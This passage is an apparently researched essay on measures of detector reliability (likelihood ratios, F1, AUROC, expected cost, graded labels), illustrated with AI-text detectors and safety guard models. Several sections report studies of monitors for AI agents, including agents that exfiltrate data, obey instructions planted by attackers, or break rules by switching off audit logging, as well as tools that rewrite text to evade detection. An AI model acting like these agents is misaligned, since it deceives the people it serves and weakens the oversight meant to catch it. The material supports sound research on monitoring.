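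Probabilities are harder to combine. In Szolovits's example, a radiologist reports an 80% chance of lung cancer and a 20% chance of valley fever, a fungal infection, and a laboratory reports a 60% chance of lung cancer and a 40% chance of tuberculosis. The radiologist and the laboratory have each already factored in how common they think the diseases are, and the patient's doctor has no way to remove those assumptions.

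### The argument for the likelihood ratio

The philosopher José Zalabardo argued in 2009 that the LR is the right measure of confirmation. In *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, Roche reconstructs the argument as a set of conditions that any adequate measure should meet, each of which rules out one rival measure.

An example by George Schlesinger is the reason to reject the difference measure. An inspection finds a flaw in a type of aircraft, which raises the probability of a crash on any one flight from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100. Bad weather raises a soldier's probability of dying on a glider mission from 26% to 27%. The inspection seems far stronger evidence of a crash than the weather is of a death, but the probability rises by about 0.01 in both cases. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 10 million for the aircraft and 1.04 for the glider,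 and the LR is close to that ratio in each case.

When two pieces of evidence bear on the same hypothesis, the one that leaves it more probable should count as stronger. Nozick's measure fails this requirement, which rules it out. At any given base rate, a flag from detector B leaves H more probable than a flag from detector A does, but Nozick's measure ranks A's flag higher.

Zalabardo argues against the ratio by comparing evidence for different hypotheses. Suppose wheezing is as common among people with asthma as weight loss is among people with lung cancer, but people without asthma wheeze less often than people without lung cancer lose weight. Zalabardo holds that wheezing is then the stronger evidence for its disease, however common the two diseases are. In general, when two tests have the same TPR, a positive from the one with the lower FPR should count for more, whatever the base rates.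 The ratio violates this condition. A detector with A's TPR and twice its FPR has a ratio of 8.8 at a base rate of 1%, while A has a ratio of only 1.9 at a base rate of 50%.

Glass and McCartney (2015), in *A New Argument for the Likelihood Ratio Measure of Confirmation*, accept Zalabardo's conclusion but object to this last condition because it conflicts with the intuition behind the aircraft example. They describe two tests with a TPR of 95%. One has an FPR of 1/40 and raises a probability from 67% to 98.7%. The other has an FPR of 1/30 and raises a probability from 10% to 76%. Both the condition and the LR (38 versus 28.5) rank the first result as stronger evidence. But if the aircraft inspection is such strong evidence because of the large relative increase in probability, the second result should be much stronger evidence than the first, since it multiplies the probability by 7.6 rather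 than 1.5.

Their solution is a weaker condition that applies only when one piece of evidence bears on two hypotheses. If the evidence is equally probable under each hypothesis but less probable when the first is false than when the second is false, it should support the first more. Hullman's model of conference authors shows why this condition is hard to reject. A Pangram flag is almost certain both for AI-written papers and for type B authors, who have AI do the thinking as well as the writing, but its LR is about 10,000 for AI writing and only 3 for type B. The ratio is 1.67 for both, which would make the flag equally good evidence of each.

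Roche replies that the LR is still the wrong measure if confirmation means an increase in probability, which is how Glass and McCartney describe it. The increase could be measured from P(H) or from P(H given not-E), and in absolute terms or as a share of the distance to certainty. Roche finds that the LR fails on all four readings. If evidence proves a hypothesis, for example, the LR is infinite whether the hypothesis started at 1% or at 99%, although the absolute increase is 99 points in the first case and 1 point in the second. The LR can also be very large when the evidence leaves the hypothesis far from certain. It is 9,801 for evidence that raises a probability from 1% to 99%, but over 23,000 for evidence that raises it from about 1 in 2.3 million to 1%.

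In *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination*, Roche had already proposed using the LR differently, to measure how well a result separates H from not-H. Roche calls this partial discrimination and gives the example of designing a test for a disease. The ideal test would be positive for everyone with the disease and no one else. A test with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 1/20 comes closer to this ideal than one with the same TPR and an FPR of 1/10, even if the second test is for a different and much rarer disease. Zalabardo's condition about different hypotheses is reasonable for measuring partial discrimination, and Roche sees no need to choose between the two senses of confirmation.

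This is the better way to think about detectors, because a measure of a tool's evidence shouldn't change when the tool moves to another class. But it weakens the case against Nozick's measure, the difference between the TPR and the FPR. Roche notes that this difference presumably measures discrimination too, so the standard objections to it may need another look. The stronger reason to prefer the LR is that a verdict multiplies the odds by the LR. Silveira's two tests have the same J, and a doctor who knew only that figure could not work out what either result meant for a patient.

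Philosophers haven't settled which measure of support to use, even with mathematical proofs. Peter Milne showed in 1996 that the logarithm of the ratio measure is the only function that meets five constraints. In *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure* (2008), Huber showed that a slight variation of the argument leads to the log likelihood ratio instead.

Psychology helps only a little in choosing a measure of support. Crupi and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 26 people watched ten balls being drawn from an urn and judged after each draw how strongly it supported each of two hypotheses about the urn's contents. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure had an average correlation of about 0.75 with these judgments, against about 0.58 for the difference measure and 0.50 for the probability of the hypothesis itself. People were therefore judging something other than how probable the hypothesis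 had become. But Nozick's measure did almost as well as Kemeny and Oppenheim's, and the measure Crupi and colleagues favour did best. It divides the change in a hypothesis's probability by the largest change possible in that direction.

### Whether confirmation measures have a use

Brössel and Huber doubt that any of this is needed. People usually want to know whether evidence confirms a hypothesis so that they can decide how far to believe it. But Bayesians define confirmation in terms of the degrees of belief a person has or ought to have. Calculating confirmation requires those degrees of belief, so the result can't be used to set them. A teacher who computes the difference measure for a flag must already have the PPV, which is what the teacher wanted to know.

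Brössel and Huber also consider using confirmation measures to choose experiments. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure could give the value of each possible result, and averaging over the results would give the expected value of running the test. Brössel and Huber argue that most confirmation theorists have unknowingly ruled out this use, because these theorists also want known facts to count as support. For example, physicists knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and they still took it as strong evidence for the theory. But once a person is certain of E, P(H given E) equals P(H), so E can add no more support. A measure of what a new test would add must therefore give known evidence a value of zero, which these theorists want to avoid.

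In *What Is Bayesian Confirmation for?*, Bradley (2018) argues that confirmation can be defined by physical chances, such as the chance that a biased machine tosses heads, rather than by anyone's beliefs. A person can learn these chances first and then adjust their beliefs to fit. Error rates measured on labelled essays can be used in the same way, so a teacher can learn that B's flags have an LR of 600 before forming any opinion about a student. This works for the LR and other measures calculated from the TPR and FPR alone, but the difference and ratio measures still need a base rate.

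Bradley adds that confirmation is useful when people have only part of the information needed for a full calculation. Someone who gives a theory a 50% chance and learns that a new observation confirms it should raise that chance above 50%, even without knowing the exact likelihoods. In the Mercury case, a theory of confirmation can have one rule for known evidence and another for new evidence, so people can credit old evidence and still measure what a new test would add.

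Brössel and Huber are right that a teacher who has the base rate and the LR can calculate the PPV without a further measure of support. That does not settle which detector to run. The expected absolute value of Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure is 0.90 for A at any base rate. For B it is 0.43 at a base rate of 1% and 0.60 at 50%, because most of B's verdicts are weak negatives. A is therefore more informative on average, but a university that disciplines students only when it is 99% sure should still choose B. When half the essays are AI-written, the PPV is 95% for A and 99.8% for B.

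## Measuring the reliability of a whole detector

A university that buys a detector is affected by all of its verdicts, so it needs to know how reliable the whole tool is, as well as how reliable a single flag is. Most measures of a whole detector combine the same four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives), yet they can rank detectors in opposite orders. The table shows five measures for detectors A and B from the previous section and for a tool that never flags anything. A has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, and B has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0.1%.

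| Measure | Never flags, base rate 1% | A, 1% | B, 1% | A, 50% | B, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 95% | 99.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 95% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | undefined | 361 | 1,499 | 361 | 1,499 |
| Normalised expected cost, both errors equally bad (lower is better) | 1 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

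### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right:

accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPR)

Accuracy counts every error the same, and which kind of error dominates depends on the base rate. When 1% of essays are AI-written, a tool that never flags anything is 99% accurate but useless. Its accuracy is still higher than that of detector A, which catches 95% of AI-written essays, and within half a percentage point of detector B's.

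Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR, so it always ranks detectors in the same order as Youden's J. It doesn't depend on the base rate, and a tool that flags everything or nothing scores 50%. But like J, it gives misses heavy weight when the target is rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for finding early tumours in the oesophagus, warns that a model with good balanced accuracy can still raise far too many false alarms when the disease is rare. Detector A, for example, has a balanced accuracy of 95% but raises five false flags for every correct one.

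### F1 and the diagnostic odds ratio

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the PPV) and recall (the TPR):

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + misses)

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so a tool that never flags an essay gets no credit for the 99% it passes correctly. The base rate still affects F1 through precision. A has the higher F1 on a balanced test set, but B has the higher F1 at a base rate of 1%. A university with that base rate that relied on the balanced test would therefore buy the detector with the lower F1 on its own essays.

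F1 gives a miss and a false positive the same weight in its denominator, but it still favours tools that flag more. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) compares classifiers that each make 90 errors on 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are positive. F1 is 0.69 if all 90 errors are false positives, 0.55 if half are misses, and 0.18 if all are misses. Ferrer sees no merit in flagging more inputs for its own sake. Someone who minds misses more should explicitly give them a higher penalty.

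The diagnostic odds ratio is the LR of a flag divided by the LR of a negative verdict, which equals

(true positives × true negatives) / (false positives × misses)

The diagnostic odds ratio doesn't depend on the base rate, but it doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes more often. A detector with B's error rates swapped, so that it catches 99.9% of AI-written essays and flags 40% of human-written ones, has the same ratio as B, 1,499. At a base rate of 1%, only 2.5% of its flags would be right, compared with 86% of B's. The ratio can also be very large just because one error rate is tiny. Cutting B's FPR to 0.01% would raise its ratio to about 15,000, although B would still miss 40% of AI-written essays.

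### TPR at a fixed FPR, and why AUROC can mislead

So far A and B have each had one threshold. Suppose that the university can move both thresholds, with these invented results:

| FPR allowed | A's TPR | B's TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 60% |
| 1% | 50% | 65% |
| 5% | 95% | 70% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives AUROCs of 0.96 for A and 0.84 for B. A university that will tolerate one false accusation per thousand honest essays should still choose B, which catches six times as many AI-written essays at that limit. A has the higher AUROC because it does better at FPRs above 5%, which make up 95% of the horizontal axis. Below 5%, the area under B's curve is slightly larger.

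The TPR at a fixed FPR avoids this problem because it compares detectors only at the FPR limit the user has chosen. It doesn't depend on the base rate, and once the limit is set, only misses affect it. The measure is misleading when the limit is too loose for a rare target, as with the 10% limit discussed earlier. It also usually counts flags that come too late. Pramod and colleagues describe an AI agent that commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 of a transcript and mails out the stolen data at message 68. A flag at message 71 would normally count as a true positive, but they credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm. By that standard, all their monitors did poorly on attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, even though the best had an AUROC of 0.95.

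A monitor with a high AUROC may still not meet its user's needs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests monitors that use both an AI agent's activations and its observable behaviour. One had an AUROC of 0.957, but at a threshold meant to keep the FPR within 5%, its TPR was only 64%, below the target of 80%.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) show in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that most of a detector's flags can be wrong even when its AUROC is 0.879. Their detector looks for AI agents that have obeyed instructions planted by an attacker, for example in an email. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, only 7.6% of its flags are correct, or about one in thirteen, at a threshold chosen to catch 80% of the hijacked sessions used in training. That precision ranges from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many harmless sessions resemble attacks. Abbasi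 and colleagues also checked eleven published evaluations of such detectors and found that none varied the share of attacks. In the test sets that mixed attacks with harmless sessions, that share ran from 16% to 86%.

### A lower AUROC with better flags

In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026), groups of AI agents exchanged messages and then made 4,200 decisions in two simulated office tasks. In 503 of them, an agent broke a rule by switching off audit logging. Chidichimo compared ways of predicting these violations before the agent acted. Two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, read the agent's instructions and messages and estimated the probability of a violation. The other method filtered decisions using a probability taken from the acting model itself. It kept only decisions in which the messages made the forbidden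 action more likely and no single message supplied most of that support.

Chidichimo let each method flag at most 503 decisions, the number of actual violations.

| | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

The filter's AUROC is lower because it discards a fifth of the violations. If all discarded decisions share the lowest score, a discarded violation ties with almost every harmless decision, while a caught one outranks almost all of them. The AUROC is then about 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5, or 0.90. Discarding violations doesn't cause any false alarms, however. Astra and Gemini rank most violations fairly high, but each also puts between 130 and 141 harmless decisions in its top 503. An operator who must halt the agents at every flag would do better with the filter. Someone who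 needs to catch 95% of violations would have to use one of the language models with a looser threshold, because the filter can't flag the violations it discards.

These thresholds couldn't be used in practice, because nobody would know the number of violations in advance. Chidichimo also set thresholds on ordinary episodes and applied them to episodes where agents had incentives or were under pressure. The filter had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.81, while Gemini had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.66. The filter still had an unfair advantage, since it had access to the acting model's weights and knew which action to look for. Much of the filter's benefit came from the other task, in which no agent broke the rule. Without the filter, the same probability had a precision of 0.34 across both tasks but 0.96 in the logging task alone.

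### Comparison at a matched false-alarm rate

A language model that refuses harmful requests is itself a detector, and its refusals are the flags. A separate monitor is worth adding only if it catches harmful requests that the model would answer. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tests this on 15 open models. The paper mainly studies Latent Guard, a monitor that computes one average of a model's activations over harmful examples and another over harmless examples, then scores a new prompt by which average it resembles more.

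Mishra and colleagues compare the monitor's TPR with each model's refusal rate on harmful prompts. To make the comparison fair, they set the monitor's threshold separately for each model, so that the monitor flags exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refuses. Otherwise, the monitor could catch more harmful prompts just by flagging more prompts overall. They use 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, most of them reworded so that harmful requests look innocent and harmless ones look alarming. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts. The table gives the median share of harmful prompts caught at each model's own false-alarm rate.

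| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, read at the end of the request | 32% |
| Simple classifier that sees only the text | 33% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model | 40% |

Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the models' own refusals did in 13 of the 15 models, and more in none, when its score was read at the end of the request. When the score was read just before the reply, it did better than refusals in 12 models and worse in none. But by then the score closely tracked whether the model was about to refuse. Latent Guard flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused and 18% of those that the model answered. Some of these "answers" were really refusals that were miscounted because the researchers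 identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 supposed answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Latent Guard therefore mostly detects the model's own decision early, and it can't be relied on when that decision is wrong.

Even when two detectors are compared at the same false-positive rate, the result depends on which harmless prompts were used to set the threshold. The linear probe caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than refusals did when the threshold was set using only ordinary requests with a violent-sounding word added. It caught 8 points fewer than refusals did when the threshold was set using only harmless requests worded like jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules).

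### Jabarian and Imas's audit of AI-text detectors

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) applied the same idea to four AI-text detectors: Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and an open-source classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model. Its corpus contains 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage.

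For the main results, Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold separately for each genre, choosing the one with the highest Youden's J. They also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. Ranges in the table cover the different genres and AI models.

| Detector | Highest FPR | Highest miss rate | AUROC | Miss rate after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
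| Pangram | 0.75% | 2% | 0.998–1 | 0–5% |
| Originality.ai | 2.2% | 4.5% | 0.98–1 | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 7% | 0.96–1 | 26–77% |
| RoBERTa | 78% | 51% | 0.40–0.78 | 15–95% |

These error rates somewhat understate the errors to expect on new passages, because the thresholds were chosen on the same passages used to test them. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's FPR was at most 2.5% in every genre. GPTZero missed as many as 44% of the AI passages in one small group of news snippets. Originality.ai rejected some of these passages as too short, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of that test. They also calculated the average fee per AI passage caught, which was 2.3 cents for Pangram, 4.2 for Originality.ai and 5.7 for GPTZero.

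A university that chooses its threshold by J can't set its own limit on false accusations. Giving every detector the same threshold doesn't work either, because detectors score on different scales. At a threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, although it missed less than 5% in every genre at its best thresholds. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose a "policy cap". The user sets the highest acceptable FPR, then adjusts each detector's threshold to meet it and compares the miss rates. The user can instead cap the miss rate and compare FPRs.

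| Cap on FPR | Pangram misses | Originality.ai misses | GPTZero misses | RoBERTa misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% | over 99% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% | over 99% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% | 97–98% |

GPTZero goes from catching nearly all AI passages to catching none because it gives very few intermediate scores. It flagged the same share of human passages, 0.71%, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. About 14 human passages apparently scored as high as the AI ones, so GPTZero could meet a 0.5% cap on flagged human passages only by flagging nothing. At a 1% cap, it missed fewer AI passages than Originality.ai for three of the four AI models, although Originality.ai had the higher AUROC in nearly every genre. A buyer choosing between the two would therefore need to know the cap before looking at the results.

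The audit also tried an FPR cap of 0.01%, but its 1,992 human passages are too few to test a cap that low. A single false positive already gives an FPR of 0.05%. Pangram had that FPR under this cap and missed 1–2% of AI text. Even zero false positives would be compatible with a true FPR of about 0.15%.

### Expected cost

A policy cap limits one error without considering how common AI writing is or how much harm each error does. Expected cost includes both:

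expected cost = cost of a miss × base rate × (1 − TPR) + cost of a false positive × (1 − base rate) × FPR

Ferrer divides this cost by the cost of flagging everything or of flagging nothing, whichever is lower. A result above 1 means that using the detector is worse than having none. If both kinds of error cost the same and the base rate is 1%, A scores 5.0, five times the cost of never flagging, while B halves that cost.

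Which detector is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a miss is as bad as 50 false positives, as it might be for a dangerous request to an AI system, A is better, scoring 0.15 to B's 0.40. If a false accusation is as bad as 10 undetected essays, B scores 1.4 and the university should use neither detector. The rule from the section on base rates gives the same answer, since a flag would need a PPV above 91% to justify action and B's is 86%.

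*No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* (Ferrer, 2025) shows that accuracy and balanced accuracy are versions of expected cost with particular costs assigned to errors. Accuracy makes all errors equally costly, and balanced accuracy makes an error more costly when it falls on the rarer kind of input. A researcher who reports either has assumed a set of costs, usually without saying so. Expected cost lets the user replace the test set's base rate with the one expected in practice, and it can handle more than two actions. A doctor can order more tests instead of operating or sending the patient home, and a university can ask a student for drafts instead of punishing the student or doing nothing. For these reasons, Ferrer recommends expected cost as an all-purpose measure.

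Deciding how heavily to weight each type of error is difficult. Ferrer advises consulting experts in the application, but they may disagree about how many undetected AI-written essays are as bad as one wrongly punished student, and the student may give a different answer from the university.

It is often enough to estimate roughly how bad each type of error is, because only the ratio affects the choice. In a class with a 1% base rate, B is better than no detector unless a false positive is more than about 6 times as bad as a miss. A is better than B only when a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false positive. A committee that can't agree on an exact ratio may still agree that it lies between those limits, and then it should choose B.

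Customers can do this calculation themselves if the vendor publishes the TPR and FPR at several thresholds, measured on inputs like theirs.

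## Yes-or-no verdicts compared with graded ones

A detector's TPR and FPR at several thresholds can also show how strong a particular score is as evidence. Subtracting the rates at one threshold from those at the next lower one gives the shares of AI-written and human-written texts that score between the two. The ratio of the first share to the second is the LR for that band of scores. Users can't see how the LR differs between bands if a tool reports only "flagged" or "not flagged".

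### A likelihood ratio for each band

Suppose a detector sorts texts into four bands. The likelihood ratio (LR) of a band is the share of AI texts that fall into it divided by the share of human texts that do. The numbers in the table are invented, and the last column assumes a base rate of 5%.

| Band | AI texts | Human texts | LR | Probability of AI writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 97% |
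| Medium | 20% | 0.9% | 22 | 54% |
| Low | 7% | 9% | 0.78 | 3.9% |
| None | 3% | 90% | 0.03 | 0.2% |
| High or medium, merged into a flag | 90% | 1% | 90 | 83% |
| Low or none, merged into no flag | 10% | 99% | 0.10 | 0.5% |

If a university runs this detector on 20,000 essays, 1,000 of them AI-written, it gets 1,090 flags, of which 190 are false. A dean who sees only the flags has to treat each one as 83% likely to be right. But nearly half of the flagged essays in the medium band are human-written (171 of 371), compared with only 19 of the 719 in the high band.

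A band's name can be misleading. Human texts fall into the "low" band slightly more often than AI texts do, so a "low" result is very weak evidence of human writing, but a teacher might take it as mild evidence of AI writing.

Merging "high" and "medium" verdicts into a single flag matters most when AI writing is rare. If 1% of texts are AI-written, a flagged text has a 48% chance of being AI-written, compared with 88% for a text rated "high" and 18% for one rated "medium". If 50% of texts are AI-written, all three figures are above 95%.

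### What merging loses

The LR of a merged band is an average of the separate LRs, weighted by how the human texts divide between the bands. A tenth of the human texts that the detector flags are in the high band and nine tenths are in the medium band, so

LR of the flag = 0.1 × 700 + 0.9 × 22.2 = 90

A flag reflects an average of the likelihood ratios (LRs) of the texts it covers, so it overstates the evidence against texts with LRs below that average and understates it against texts with LRs above it.

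Merging graded bands into a yes-or-no flag can never add information, and it hides which band the text fell in. Someone who sees the band can work out whether the detector would have flagged the text, so they can follow any rule based on flags, as well as rules that need the band. With the best rule for each, the expected loss with bands is therefore never higher than with flags, whatever the base rate and however bad each kind of error is.

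Suppose the university considers a false accusation nine times as bad as an undetected essay, so it should act only when it is more than 90% sure. If each undetected essay counts as 1 unit of harm, never acting causes 1,000 units. Acting on every flag causes 1,810 units (100 from misses and 1,710 from false accusations), which is worse than having no detector. Acting only on "high" causes 471 units (300 from misses and 171 from false accusations). The detector therefore helps this university only if its verdicts are graded, in which case it can reduce the harm by more than half.

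Merging bands loses no information when they have the same LR, because each would change the odds by the same amount. Merging bands with different LRs can also be harmless for a user who would take the same action on either. At a base rate of 50%, this university would act on both "high" and "medium", so a single flag would serve it equally well. It would need the separate bands again if AI writing became rarer.

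### Labels tested on essays from before ChatGPT

The labels of commercial tools work like bands. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* measures how often these labels are wrong on human writing. It covers 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day before that year's deadline, so nearly every flag on an essay from 2020 to 2022 is a false positive.

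GPTZero labels each essay "AI", "human" or "mixed" and rates its confidence in the label as low, medium or high. "AI" means that AI produced most of the text, including by rewriting a human draft. "Human" means that people wrote all of it, and "mixed" means that it contains both kinds of writing. Pangram uses the same three labels without confidence levels. The ranges in the table cover the three years before ChatGPT's release.

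| What counts as a flag | Essays falsely flagged | Applicants with at least one false flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

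GPTZero labelled the other 98.4% to 99.0% of essays "human". Counting "AI" labels at any confidence as positives adds 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points to the false positive rate, while counting "mixed" labels adds much more. Together, the two changes cause the roughly tenfold rise mentioned earlier, for example from 0.1% to 1.4% in 2020.

An applicant is more likely to be wrongly flagged than any one essay because each essay is another chance for an error. If an essay has a probability f of a false flag and the errors are independent, an applicant with n essays has a probability of at least one false flag of

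1 − (1 − f)^n

With f at 1.4% and five essays, the formula gives 6.8%, while the actual figure for GPTZero's loosest rule in 2020 was 6.4%. Several other figures were also slightly below the formula's predictions, probably because false flags cluster on writers whose style misleads the tool. A university that investigates anyone with even one flagged essay should therefore look at the error rate per applicant. The researchers did so and used only the two rules that kept this rate below 1% on average: GPTZero's "AI" label with high confidence and Pangram's "AI" label.

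The main result depended heavily on which GPTZero labels were counted as AI use. In 2025, 56% of applicants had at least one essay that GPTZero labelled "AI" with high confidence, but 76% had at least one that it labelled "AI" or "mixed" at any confidence. The programme banned even partial use of AI, so counting only high-confidence "AI" labels probably misses many violations.

The "mixed" label can still be good evidence when AI use is common. In 2025, GPTZero gave this label to about 21% of essays. If it still gave the label to about 1% of human essays, then at most about one in twenty essays labeled "mixed" was written without AI.

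### How strong the evidence is and how much AI wrote

A graded verdict can describe either the strength of the evidence that AI wrote a text or how much of the text AI wrote. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that a score of "50% AI" is ambiguous for this reason. It could mean that the detector is certain that AI wrote half of the document, or that there is a 50% chance that AI wrote all of it. If a rule bans AI, only the first would prove a violation.

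Commercial tools use percentages in both ways. GPTZero's help page explains that "100% AI" expresses confidence in the label for the whole document and does not mean that AI wrote every sentence. The percentage in Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* is the share of the document's prose that the tool identifies as likely AI-written. A teacher who gets 60% from each tool has therefore learned two different things. (Whether a confidence percentage is an accurate probability is a separate matter, which the next section discusses.)

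Turnitin's report grades the amount of AI writing in a document, but it is nearly yes-or-no about how strong the evidence of AI use is. Turnitin (2023) gives a single false positive rate, below 1%, for all documents in which the detector found more than 20% AI writing. A teacher can't tell from this rate whether a report of 90% is stronger evidence of some AI use than a report of 25%.

The "mixed" label was meant to separate how much of a document is AI-written from how confident the detector is. Adam and colleagues tested it by training three versions of their model. One learned "mixed" as its own category, one learned to label mixed documents as AI, and one learned to give them the label that fit most of their sentences. All three were about equally good at telling wholly human documents from wholly AI ones. On 40,000 documents, a fifth of them mixed, the version with the "mixed" category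 was the most accurate. The other two had no such category, so they called a document mixed if the average AI probability of its sentences fell in a middle range. But an average of 50% can come from a document that is clearly half AI or from one where every sentence is uncertain.

A detector can also label texts "mixed" simply because they are hard to classify. *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Educational Content* (2025) tested an older version of GPTZero on texts about cybersecurity. GPTZero labelled 56 wholly AI texts and 15 wholly human texts "mixed", and correctly classified only 3 AI texts and 18 human texts. In that version, the "mixed" label often indicated little more than uncertainty in the classification.

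Someone who wants to know how much AI contributed also has to decide what to measure. GPTZero classifies a human draft polished by AI as "AI", with "polished" as a subcategory, so a student who asked a chatbot to fix an essay's grammar could get the same main label as one who asked it to write the essay. In a test on 4,631 AI-polished drafts, GPTZero identified 4,175 as polished, but labelled 247 as AI without the subcategory and 205 as human.

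*MixDetect* (2026) defines the overall amount of AI editing as scope multiplied by intensity. Light changes throughout an essay can therefore score the same as a complete rewrite of one paragraph, although a teacher might punish only the rewrite. *MixDetect* instead predicts a score for each word, so a reader can see where the editing is.

AI editing may change a text in different ways from AI writing, not just to a lesser degree. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared about 45,000 human-written and AI-written texts with 273,420 human texts that AI had edited. Wholly AI-written texts had a more varied vocabulary and a more even spread of word frequencies than human ones. Editing increased the variety only slightly, but made the frequencies less even. A score that rises from human to fully AI-written text therefore need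 not rise steadily with the amount of editing. Goedecke, in *AI detection tools cannot prove that text is AI-generated*, suggests that training on texts with different amounts of AI editing plausibly produces a better detector than training on "AI or not", because the model learns a number from each example.

### Guard models with a label in between

The same distinction applies to safety classifiers, because a request can be probably dangerous or certainly slightly dangerous. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, labels prompts and responses "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines content as controversial if its harmfulness depends on context or if applications may have different rules about it. An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe in a strict product and as safe in a permissive one.

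This definition describes what the label is meant to capture, but the team found its controversial examples by looking for disagreement between models. It split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, varying the ratio of safe to unsafe examples so that one was strict and the other loose. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked texts "controversial" when the two models disagreed. Reasonable rules differ on some of these texts, but others may just be hard for the models to classify, so the label probably combines doubt about the policy with doubt about the text.

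The Qwen team also trained a version without the middle label. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for the 4-billion-parameter model on four public sets of prompts.

| Test set | Two labels only | "Controversial" treated as unsafe | "Controversial" treated as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |

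On the first three sets, counting "controversial" as safe or unsafe, whichever fits the set better, beats the two-label model by 5 to 10 points, but the opposite choice scores below the two-label model. On Aegis 2.0 the extra label doesn't help. The report's headline averages use the better-scoring choice for each set, and an operator could match that only by knowing which choice suits its own rules. The choice matters much less for responses than for prompts. The Qwen team suggests that some test sets label borderline prompts safe because the AI system may still answer them safely.

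In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether an operator could get the same flexibility by moving the threshold of an ordinary guard model. They sorted 4,000 prompts and responses into five levels of severity, from benign to extreme. A strict rule allowed only benign content, a moderate rule also allowed low severity, and a loose rule allowed everything below high severity. Even with thresholds chosen separately for each rule, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose rule than under the strict one. A model trained to separate safe from unsafe content can give an insult and a bomb recipe the same high probability of being unsafe, in which case no threshold can separate them.

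Part of this fall comes from a change in the base rate. Half of the test items are unsafe under the strict rule but only a quarter are under the loose one, and a lower base rate reduces F1 even if TPR and FPR stay the same. A classifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% under both rules would have an F1 of 0.90 under the strict rule and 0.82 under the loose one. The drop of just over 8% that Ding and colleagues report for GPT-5 could therefore come largely from this change.

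The FlexGuard model gives a severity score from 0 to 100, and the operator chooses a threshold, such as 20 for strict rules or 60 for loose ones. But severity is hard to grade. When a language model proposed labels for the test items, human annotators agreed with it on only 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses.

### The case for a plain verdict

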